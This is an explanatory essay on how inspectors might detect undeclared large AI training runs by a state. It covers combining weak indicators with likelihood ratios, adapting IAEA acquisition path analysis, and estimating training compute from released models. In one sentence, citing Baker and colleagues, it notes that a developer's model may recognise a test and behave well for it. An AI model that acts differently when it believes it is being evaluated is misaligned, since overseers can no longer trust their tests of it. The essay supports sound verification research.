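# Combining weak indicators of undeclared AI training into a case for inspection

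## What undeclared training is and why one indicator rarely proves it

An undeclared training run is a large AI training computation that a state or company has not reported, although an agreement requires it to. No such agreement exists yet, but researchers have spent several years working out how to check compliance with one. They keep finding that the outward signs of a secret run (a heavy power load, a new building, a shipment of chips, a rumour from an employee) can have many other explanations.

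Training is the stage in which a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it over enormous amounts of data. The whole job is called a training run, and for the largest models it keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second, which is often confused with this total, measures speed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

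Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100e. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a 100-day run needs about 29,000 H100e to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and about 290,000 to reach 10²⁷. The conversion is rough, since memory and networking also matter. Limits on computation are appealing in large part because anyone running 29,000 chips needs a building, a power line and a supplier.

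A declared data centre is one that the state has reported, along with its location and stock of chips. The declaration doesn't cover how the chips are used, so an undeclared training run can take place in a declared data centre.

### A proposed agreement, and the real diplomacy

Suppose a group of states has agreed to report every training run above a fixed size, along with the large data centres on their territory. A technical body receives the reports and compares them with whatever else it can learn. If it finds a discrepancy, it can ask for access to a site.

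This is a proposal, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a similar one, a deal between the United States and China. Both countries would declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of big clusters would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested a breach, the secretariat would request managed access, meaning a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Daley does not offer this as a blueprint. The deal works only if both countries value warning of the other's progress more than the chance to surprise the other. A country that expected a short lead to become a lasting one would have little reason to sign.

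In late 2026, governments were still far from requiring declarations or inspections of AI training. The US and Chinese presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in September on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and US officials expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump also said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement requires anyone to declare a training run or admit an inspector.

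These proposals come from outside government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the FLOP used in training runs and track chips to check compliance. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of AI companies published a letter in July 2026 calling for a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes a more modest proposal that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland's reason is that the obvious way around almost any restriction is to do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors, which is also a problem for stricter schemes.

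### How the verification studies divide the work

Wasil and colleagues compiled an early list of ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, sorted by whose permission each one needs. Five need little or no permission from the suspect: remote sensing (chiefly satellite images), whistleblowers, monitoring of electricity use, customs data and financial intelligence. Three need the suspect to let inspectors visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two, tracking where chips are and having chips report forbidden uses, depend on rules about how manufacturers build the hardware.

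In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) started from the ways a state could cheat. It could misreport what it did with its declared computing power, or report it truthfully and hope that nobody notices a broken rule. It could also leave things out of its declarations, either by using a declared data centre for an undeclared purpose or by hiding a whole data centre or a scattered collection of chips. Undeclared training falls into this last group.

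Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of checking to counter all of these: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements because these are less robust. The layers that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation, but those that rely on hardware could probably be circumvented until much more research is done.

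The third study, *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues, draws its main distinction between unilateral methods, which one state can use on another without its help, and cooperative ones, in which the suspect actively helps to show that it complied. Unilateral methods can reveal the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in chips and power, but little about what the chips are calculating. Most of the evidence available before an inspection is unilateral, so a case for inspection will tend to be strongest on buildings and weakest on training, which is what it needs to show. Harack and colleagues also assumed, to be cautious, that developers will be able to spread one run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case no single site would have to look large.

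All three groups want the methods used together, though they picture the benefit differently. Wasil and colleagues borrow the "Swiss cheese" image, in which each slice has holes and the next slice covers them. A camouflaged data centre may escape a satellite and still show up in electricity data. A country that makes its own chips may leave no trace at customs, and inspectors at its chip factories could fill that gap. Baker and colleagues stress the weakest link: a sensible cheat picks the route on which detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance on that route. (They note an exception, a cheat who spreads small violations over several routes.)

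Both pictures are right, but extra indicators only help if they cover the same route to undeclared training. A state that trains in secret inside a declared data centre doesn't need to build or import anything new, so adding customs records to satellite images does almost nothing to expose it. Five indicators may therefore be worth less than their number suggests, depending on which ways of cheating each could expose. Nuclear inspectors have a method for working out what the possible ways are.

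These schemes make little use of released models, and none of the ten methods on the 2024 list involves examining one. Baker and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on public products: a state may keep its most important models private, a developer may recognise the test and behave well for it, and a model's behaviour is not the same as its training history. The last reason is a particular problem for model forensics, the attempt to infer from a finished model how its developer trained it and with how much computation.

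Sources disagree about how ready the verification tools are. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on what data centres compute could not be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, takes a similar view of the present, saying that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues instead that low technology is enough, with American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies who have broad physical access and the right to read internal messages and work logs. That might well work for companies both sides know about, but it helps much less with undeclared sites, because there must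 be a reason to pick a site before inspectors can be sent there. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, written with James McKeon, adds from nuclear experience that the main obstacles to strong verification have been political, even where the technology also fell short.

### Whether, where, and whether to look

An analyst has to separate whether a violation happened, where it happened, and whether there is enough evidence to justify an inspection. Discussions of suspected cheating tend to conflate these questions, but an indicator can help answer one and be useless for another. A surprisingly capable model can be evidence that a large training run took place, but it reveals almost nothing about where. A satellite image of a huge new hall with cooling equipment identifies a location without showing whether anyone trains models there.

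The last question also depends on the harm an inspection can do. Its purpose is to find out, so evidence too weak to support an accusation can still justify an inspection. But inspections expose secrets, and one that finds nothing uses up goodwill. Daley recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty that the parties signed later that year left out underground tests.

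An inspection is one of several possible responses to ambiguous signs. Baker and colleagues list escalating steps: asking for clarification, opening a focused investigation, demanding more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demanding a temporary halt at particular clusters, and imposing partial penalties. Evidence too weak to justify one step may still justify the step before it.

### What one indicator can do

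From here on, an indicator is an observation that is more likely if an undeclared run took place than if it did not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely. The prior odds are the odds that an undeclared run took place, before the analyst considers the indicator. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

In a hypothetical group of 100 states in similar positions, 10 run undeclared training and 90 do not, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Of the states that run undeclared training, 60 per cent show an unexplained rise in electricity use. So do 10 per cent of the others, because they have opened smelters or ordinary data centres. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 6 (60 divided by 10) gives new odds of 6 to 9.

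Counting the states gives the same answer. Six cheats and nine honest states show the rise, so 6 of the 15 states that show it, or 40 per cent, are cheats. The indicator raises the probability that a state is cheating from 10 to 40 per cent, but the state is still more likely to be honest.

To reach 95 per cent from the same starting point, a single indicator would need a likelihood ratio of 171. Even if every cheating state showed the sign, no more than about one honest state in 171 could show it too. Power loads, new buildings and chip imports have far lower ratios, because honest states routinely have them for innocent reasons. This is the main reason for combining indicators. A second one with a ratio of 6 would take the odds to 36 to 9, which is 80 per cent, provided the two do not go wrong for the same reason.

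### An invented case

The state, the developer and the model in what follows are all invented, and so are the numbers.

An agreement requires its members to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. One member state has declared data centres but no runs. A developer there then releases a model, and analysts estimate that its training took about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the threshold. They think the estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, giving a range of about 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Four other indicators follow, all weak.

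| Indicator | What analysts have | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | Estimated training of about 10²⁷ FLOP | The developer got the capability more cheaply than the estimate assumes |
| Electricity use | An industrial site draws more power than its stated business explains | A new factory line, or computing other than training |
| Satellite images | Large cooling equipment at the same site | An ordinary data centre that runs finished models for customers |
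| Chip trade records | More advanced chips entered the state than its declared data centres hold | Resale abroad, stock in warehouses, many small buyers |
| Insider report | One person describes a large unreported training project | A misunderstanding, a grudge, or a project that never went ahead |

The model alone doesn't prove undeclared training, even though the bottom of the range is three times the limit. The factor of three covers error in the estimate only if the developer trained the model in the ordinary way. The developer may have used distillation, training on the outputs of someone else's model, which can give high capability for little computation. Or it may have started from weights that another company had published and added a comparatively small run of its own. In either case, the developer's own computation could fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, far outside the stated range. If the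 developer trained the model in a rented data centre abroad, the estimate would be correct, but the state might still have had nothing to declare. That depends on whether the agreement puts the duty to declare on the developer's home country or on the country where the chips are.

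## Listing the ways a state could train in secret: the IAEA method applied to AI

The innocent explanations in the invented case came from asking what else could have produced each indicator. That method fails if nobody thinks of the right explanation, such as the rented data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not supply material for weapons, has a more orderly procedure. Before any suspicious sign appears, its analysts list the routes by which a particular state could obtain what it has promised not to obtain. The agency adopted this procedure after failing badly in Iraq.

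### From facilities to states

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors spent most of their effort checking what governments had declared. States without nuclear weapons sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which they declare all their nuclear material and the agency verifies the declaration. Checklists from the late 1980s set how often inspectors visited each type of facility and what they did there, with little regard for what else the country had. The agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, even though Iraq had signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

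According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), these agreements gave the agency a duty to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if everything on it is as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. In practice inspectors had concentrated on correctness. In the invented case, the state's list of data centres may be correct but incomplete.

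In 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved a model "additional protocol", an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, such as visits to factories that make sensitive equipment and environmental sampling away from declared sites. If a state has both this protocol and a safeguards agreement in force, and a full evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, the agency concludes that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it draws that conclusion only for declared material. An AI agreement that provided for declarations but no wider access would likewise let its technical body confirm what a state declared, but not rule out undeclared activity.

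Since 2004 the agency has used the term "state-level concept" for judging a state's nuclear programme as a whole, from all relevant information. It has the same three general objectives for every state with a comprehensive agreement: to detect declared material going missing, undeclared work in declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. Its analysts use these to set technical objectives for each state, such as detecting undeclared reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel). A document called the state-level approach lists ways to meet each technical objective, and an annual plan based on it sets out the visits and desk work.

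Six "state-specific factors" shape the approach:

- the type of agreement in force and the conclusion the agency has drawn so far
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the competence of its national system for accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections
- how the state cooperates with the agency
- the agency's past experience in the state

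The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes an evaluation group for each state with a safeguards agreement, made up of agency staff with the relevant expertise. The group continually compares the state's declarations with inspection results, open sources and information from third parties, and follows up any inconsistencies. The agency draws a conclusion about the state once a year. An equivalent group for AI would bring together people who read satellite images, people who read customs records and people who test models, because a gap in one record often looks trivial to someone who has not seen the others.

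The IAEA had state-level approaches in place for 53 states in 2013 and developed five more in 2018, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019). It has since tightened the procedure, and by the end of June 2025 it had written or updated approaches for 45 states under the tighter rules, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025). That figure leaves out older approaches the agency has not yet revised. At that date, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some kind.

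### Acquisition path analysis

An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain something prohibited, here nuclear material that it could use in a weapon. The IAEA analyses these paths in four stages, which Renda, Kim and colleagues describe in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*, a paper for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

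Analysts first gather what they know about the state's past, present and planned nuclear activities. Then they list the technically plausible paths, meaning those by which the state could acquire one "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a first bomb needs, within five years. They assess whether the state has the skills and equipment for each step, then estimate how long the whole path would take.

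In an example from the IAEA, a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. Analysts set a technical objective for detecting each step, because discovering any one of them could expose the plan.

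The analysis covers what a state could do, not what it intends to do. This keeps it technical, but it also means a long list of paths isn't evidence of cheating. A rich country with a large nuclear industry will have many paths even if it is honest.

Under the revised procedure, the IAEA sorts paths by length into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). Short paths and those that involve the most sensitive material get higher detection goals. Analysts then set a performance target for each technical objective so that the targets together meet the detection goals for every path. They choose inspections and desk work to meet those targets.

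### The formal version

Much of this procedure depends on expert judgement. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues describe a three-part version that a computer can run and other people can reproduce.

The first is network modelling. The analyst draws a graph in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. An arrow can stand for diversion from a declared facility, misuse of one, secret processing or undeclared import. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the arrows for misusing one but always keeps those for secret enrichment. Experts grade each arrow from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the average is the arrow's weight. For each technical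 objective, they also estimate the cost to the inspectors and how likely the inspectors would be to miss each process while pursuing that objective.

In the second part, network analysis, software finds every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along each one. A low total means the path is attractive. The software ranks all the paths and discards none, since a cheating state might choose an unattractive path because nobody is watching it.

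The last part, strategic assessment, models inspection as a game between the state and the inspectorate. The state either complies or picks a path, and the inspectorate picks a combination of technical objectives. If *d* is the value to the state of succeeding on a path, *b* the penalty for being caught and *β* the chance that the inspectors miss everything, then the expected value of cheating is *dβ* − *b*(1 − *β*). The value of *d* is 1 for the most attractive path and one half for a path with twice its total weight. Complying without a false alarm is worth zero. Cheating therefore has a negative expected value if the chance of detection is above *d*/(*d* + *b*). The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own, and for the cheapest inspection plan that makes compliance the state's best choice.

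The group tried the method on an invented state with a complex civil nuclear industry. The software found 2,060 paths, and the researchers selected 21 for the game. The most attractive path, secretly importing ready-made weapons-usable uranium, had a total weight of 2.33. To deter it, inspectors needed a 90 per cent chance of detection. The path of diverting low-enriched uranium and misusing a declared plant to enrich it further had a weight of 3.0, and inspectors needed an 88 per cent chance of detection to deter it. Even for the least attractive of the 21, which had a weight of 12.0, they needed a 64 per cent chance.

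The required detection probabilities fall so slowly because the researchers assumed a state would lose little by being caught. The IAEA had in the past treated 90 per cent detection as sufficient at the most sensitive facilities, and the researchers worked backwards from that figure to a loss one ninth as large as the value of success. If the loss equalled the value of success, a 50 per cent chance of detection would deter a state even on the most attractive path. The percentages are based on an old inspection convention, not on what sanctions or exposure would do to a government.

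Inspectors can calculate their chance of noticing missing material at a declared plant. The chance of detecting a secret plant is harder to calculate, because the plant could be anywhere and it isn't clear in advance what would reveal it. Listner and colleagues offer four ways to estimate that chance.

- **Analogy.** Inspectors using every available measure miss about 10 per cent of violations at declared facilities, so assume the same for undeclared ones. With half the measures in use, detection falls from 90 to 45 per cent. The authors concede that these figures are almost impossible to validate.
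- **Bayes' theorem.** Experts estimate how probable each piece of information is with and without the secret activity, and a simulation shows how often the evidence would fail to trigger an alarm. This needs a prior probability of cheating. Fairness suggests using the same one for every state, which, as the authors admit, "hardly reflects reality".
- **History.** Count the violations that inspectors caught and those they missed. There are very few.
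- **Process.** Estimate the error at each of five stages of intelligence work, from planning to reporting, and combine them. If each stage had a 10 per cent chance of losing the signal, independently of the others, the whole process would lose it 41 per cent of the time.

None of these gives a figure that an AI inspectorate could use. The analogy approach would be the worst choice, even though it looks the easiest to copy. It starts from a measured success rate at declared sites, and nobody has one for data centres. The ranked list of paths is more useful because it needs no detection probabilities.

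### Paths to an undeclared training run

The method can be applied to more than nuclear material. *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016) uses the same graphs and game-theoretic models for arms control in general, mapping the paths a state could take to secret weapons, materials "or some other military capability". *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, by Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, describes an exercise held in November 2014 to test whether a state-level approach would work for arms control agreements.

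For AI, the prohibited outcome is a finished, undeclared training run above the agreement's limit. The three general objectives carry over fairly well. Missing nuclear material corresponds to declared chips that have left their data centre, undeclared work in a declared facility to an undeclared run in a declared data centre, and an undeclared facility to a hidden site. Renting computing power abroad has no close nuclear equivalent.

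The table adds innocent explanations, which the nuclear method doesn't list as paths. An analyst explaining a particular set of observations needs to consider these as well as the violations. Any of the violations might also produce a capable model, but outsiders could observe it only if the developer released it.

| Explanation | Is it an undeclared run? | Indicators it would tend to leave | Indicators it would not necessarily leave |
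|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site with diverted chips | Yes | Unexplained power use, cooling equipment, more chips in the country than in its declared centres, staff who know | A released model |
| Undeclared use of a declared centre | Yes | Staff who know, records inside the centre | New buildings, extra chip imports, power use at any other site |
| Rented computing abroad | Depends on who has to declare | Payments, the provider's records, staff who know | Power use, buildings or chip imports at home |
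| Many small sites | Yes | More chips than declared, staff at several places | One site with a striking power load or cooling plant |
| Distillation, or further training of published weights | No, if the developer's own run is below the limit | A model that looks more expensive than it was | Missing chips, a large power load, staff who know of a large run |
| Better algorithms | No, if the run is below the limit | A model that looks more expensive than it was | The same as for distillation |
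| Ordinary data centre that runs finished models | No | Power use, cooling equipment, more chips than declared | A surprisingly capable new model, staff who know of a large run |

All five indicators in the invented case fit the first row, which makes the hidden site look like the obvious answer. But two innocent rows together do nearly as well. The developer may have distilled its model from someone else's, while an unrelated company runs a data centre at the industrial site. That would account for everything except the insider, who could be mistaken. (If the agreement also requires states to declare large data centres, that company's site might still be a breach, though a different one.)

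The rows can also combine in a way that sends inspectors to the wrong place. Suppose the developer did carry out a run of 10²⁷ floating-point operations, but inside a declared centre, and the industrial site belongs to somebody else. The model estimate and the insider would both be right, yet inspectors who visited the suspicious site would find no training there. Analysts therefore have to consider combinations of rows and ask which indicators come from the same activity.

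Whether an agreement covers training on rented computers depends on its wording. Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. An AI agreement with similar wording would probably cover a training run that a government controlled in a foreign data centre, but whether it would cover a private company's run is less clear.

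Path length is in one respect easier to estimate for AI. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million H100e-days (one H100e-day is one H100-equivalent running for a day). A developer with 5,000 H100e outside the declared centres would need about 580 days to reach the limit. It would need almost 16 years to produce the model in the invented case, at 10²⁷ operations, and nearly five years even at the bottom of the estimated range, 3 × 10²⁶. A gap of 5,000 chips could therefore support a suspicion that the state broke the limit, but it could not explain this model, and analysts should not count the gap and the model as evidence for the same hidden run.

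The arithmetic covers only the training run. A state also needs time to get chips, power and engineers, but it saves most of that time by using a declared data centre. This path would probably rank as the most attractive under Listner and colleagues' scoring system, and it also leaves the least for outsiders to see. Nuclear inspectors check for misuse of declared plants by going inside them regularly, but Harack and colleagues found that there is not yet a reliable way to verify what a data centre computes.

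### Why the list comes before the evidence

An analyst who writes the table before seeing the satellite images has to commit to what each explanation predicts. Otherwise, the analyst will be tempted to describe a hidden site that looks like the images, and every indicator will then seem to fit, partly because the analyst chose details that match.

Listing the expected indicators before the search also lets analysts use missing ones as evidence. If a hidden site should produce a gap in the chip records and a careful search finds none, a hidden site becomes less likely, but the likelihood of a secret run in a declared centre barely changes. Without written predictions, analysts can easily treat a missing indicator as neutral, or even as a sign of clever concealment. Concealment does happen and can reasonably go on the list, but analysts should then state beforehand how often they expect it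 to succeed.

Nuclear analysts can base their predictions on the IAEA's Physical Model, a collection of documents that lists the signs each nuclear technology tends to leave. According to Renda and colleagues, a strong indicator in the model is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, a medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. The same indicator can have different grades for different paths. A heavy power load is close to a medium indicator of a single large hidden site, because the chips cannot run without electricity. It is only a weak indicator of undeclared training in general, because the developer might have rented its computing abroad. An AI inspectorate would have to write its own version of the Physical Model and revise it much more often.

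A list drawn up in advance also protects a government under suspicion. If the technical body checks every member against the same paths, that government can't easily complain that analysts invented a theory for it. Governments have made this complaint about nuclear inspections.

### The dispute over fairness

At the Board's meetings in September 2013, some member states questioned the state-level concept, which tailors inspections to each state, and asked for more information. Critics feared that state-specific factors would let officials decide how closely to inspect a state based on their opinions of its government. The agency held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, then published its longer explanation.

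In that document the IAEA replied that the list of six factors was exhaustive and rested on factual, technical information. It promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, to consult each state on its approach, and to rigorously check information from open sources and third parties. The concept would create no new rights or obligations. The earlier report had already ruled out weighing political considerations or using the factors to grade states.

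This answers the charge of discrimination better than the charge of subjectivity. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, considered numerical measures for the factors and decided that the general characteristics behind them "cannot be meaningfully quantified", although some elements can have performance indicators. Somebody still has to judge how well a state cooperates. Cooley and Moran limit the effect of that judgment by separating cooperation from capability. A state that files its reports late may need more inspection effort, but it has the same acquisition paths as before. The rule would suit AI too, since poor cooperation with inspectors does not give a government more chips.

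The agency's later reforms reduce the room for judgement further. In a 2019–2023 project, it standardised how analysts assess a state's abilities. Experts from 13 countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped to define a model secret facility with standard processing times. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec et al., 2026) describes software that takes an evaluation group through the path analysis and calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet its targets. The IAEA found that almost all the states reviewed could expect the same number of visits or fewer. Involving potential critics in setting the standard times was sensible, and an AI body could do the same for chips and training runs.

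Estimates can be consistent and still be biased. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods and the historical record, and concluded that estimates of how long a path would take can be very uncertain and open to bias. They also called replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious, and said the question should be settled with evidence. The earlier paper by Renda and colleagues cites an academic study of American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, which found that underestimates could be as large as five years, the limit the IAEA uses to decide whether a path is plausible. A state might therefore already have a capability that analysts think is five years away. One reason is that wartime urgency can speed up a programme. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, took less than half the nearly two decades that the same work would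 have taken in peacetime.

Estimates this poor can still help analysts decide which paths to examine first, but they are a bad reason to remove one from the list. In AI, analysts will be strongly tempted to do so, and might dismiss a hidden site because they believe the state could not have built it so quickly.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear safeguards depend on accounting for material. This can reveal misuse because diverted uranium is missing from where it should be, and fuel changes composition in a reactor. A chip used for 100 days in an undeclared training run is still in its rack and looks the same as before. Counting chips can therefore show that some are missing, but not what the rest were used for.

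Chips are also general-purpose. Few innocent activities need a reprocessing plant, while banks, hospitals, film studios and weather services all have reasons to buy computing power. Nuclear analysts can treat some equipment as suspicious in itself, but most of what an AI analyst sees will be legal nearly everywhere it appears.

A training run produces a file that people can copy. A state could steal the weights of a powerful model, or download them if the developer published them, and gain the capability without taking any step on the paths in the table. This would not violate an agreement that limits training runs. Better algorithms also weaken the limit, because each improvement lets a developer get more from the same 10²⁶ operations. Even if the list of paths stays accurate, a state could eventually gain the capability that the limit was meant to prevent with a training run below it.

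The paths for AI also have fewer steps to detect. In the IAEA's plutonium example, inspectors could detect any of four steps. If they had a 50 per cent chance of missing each one, and the chances were independent, they would miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. An undeclared run in a declared centre has perhaps two detectable steps, the decision to misuse the centre and the run itself, so the same calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of missing both. The real figure could well be higher, because the same secrecy might hide both steps.

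AI developers often want customers, and once they release a model, anyone can examine it for evidence of undeclared training. Nuclear inspectors seldom have this kind of evidence, because a state that builds a bomb in secret keeps it.

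## What a released model shows about its training

The computation used to train a language model depends mainly on how many parameters, or weights, the model has and how much text its developer trained it on. Anyone who knows both numbers can calculate the size of the training run in one line. Outsiders usually know at most one of them, so they have to estimate, and they can be wrong by a factor of three, or thirty if their information is poor.

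### Counting the operations

The usual rule is that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the research group's database of AI models, explains the factor of six. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text twice, every token counts twice.

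Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. The training compute would be 6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (4.2 × 10¹³), or about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the estimate in the invented case.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule counts only those active parameters. If the model above used 400 billion of its 4 trillion parameters for each token, its training took about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the agreement's limit.

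When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can count its total and active parameters. They can't count the training tokens from the weights, so they rely on the developer's statements or assume that the model was trained on about as much text as similar models. An analyst who knows the parameters exactly and the tokens to within a factor of three knows the total training compute to within a factor of three. The invented case assumes roughly this uncertainty.

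Estimating a model's size is harder if customers can only send it questions over the internet. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates size from how well a model recalls obscure facts. A model can't work out the founding year of a minor museum from other facts, so it has to store the year, which takes parameters. Li put about 1,300 questions to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Li then left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90 per cent range was a factor of 3.2 either way.

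Li's method underestimates the size of a model that often declines to answer. Its estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters to 236 billion, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Above a trillion parameters, the method is calibrated on only two models. Factual knowledge also follows a model's total parameters more closely than its active ones, but the formula needs the active ones. An analyst who used Li's figure directly in it could overstate the computation tenfold for a model like the one described above.

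Even without that mistake, independent errors of a factor of 3.2 in the size and 3 in the token count would make the total uncertain by a factor of about five.

### Working back from test scores

The other approach estimates training computation from test scores, without using parameter or token counts. Epoch AI collects models whose training computation is on record and, for each of many tests, fits a curve of score against computation. It then uses the curves to find the computation that would normally produce the new model's scores. Epoch AI advises comparing a model only with others trained about as efficiently.

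A small difference in score implies a large difference in estimated training computation. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, for every tenfold increase in computation. A model that scores 6 points higher than expected, perhaps because its developer prepared it well for that sort of question, therefore looks as if it was trained with about three times as much computation as it was. The estimate is even less reliable for a model that gets nearly everything right, since the test can't measure ability beyond its hardest questions.

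*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what performance a given amount of computation can reach after all later tuning. This is closer to what an inspectorate needs, because the average developer's results don't show whether anyone could have built the model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90 per cent ranges: a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The invented case uses a factor of 3, which Epoch AI reserves for models whose details are public or nearly so. With a factor of 10, the bottom of the range would be 10²⁶ FLOP, exactly the limit. With a factor of 31, it would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the limit. Epoch AI gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of the lowest grade, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about the hardware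 and the length of the training run.

Epoch AI also suggests adjusting a score-based estimate to reflect whatever else is known about the developer's computing resources. This is sensible for a database, but in a case file it could lead an analyst to count chip records twice, once in the adjusted estimate and again as a separate indicator.

### Why a cheap model can look expensive

Algorithms improve quickly enough to distort estimates of a model's size based on its capability. Li cites research in which capability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, a comparison with year-old models would overstate the number of parameters a new model needs by a factor of about eleven. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) notes that, without knowing a model's size, nobody can tell whether its capability comes from better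 algorithms, better data or scale alone. Recall of obscure facts seems less prone to this distortion. Across 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, Li found no clear gain over time in the facts a model of a given size could recall.

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, by having it write out long chains of reasoning first. This can change scores even on factual tests. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17 points on Li's questions with this setting on, enough to make it look about twelve times larger. Most models gained far less, and some scored lower. An analyst can reduce this effect by testing with the setting off, if the developer allows it.

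A correct estimate of a model's training compute can still mislead if the developer started from another company's published weights. Epoch AI counts the training of a base model towards the total for any model built on it. That is reasonable for measuring what went into the model, but an agreement on declarations depends on knowing who carried out each part of the training.

Distillation is the hardest explanation to rule out, since the developer has every reason not to mention it.

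### Testing where a model came from

Tests of origin can sometimes show whether a developer copied or distilled another model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tested whether one model was derived from another's weights. They sent the same short random prompts to a suspect model, its possible parents and a set of unrelated control models, and counted how often the suspect produced the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect agreed with one possible parent significantly more often than with any other model, they identified that candidate as the parent.

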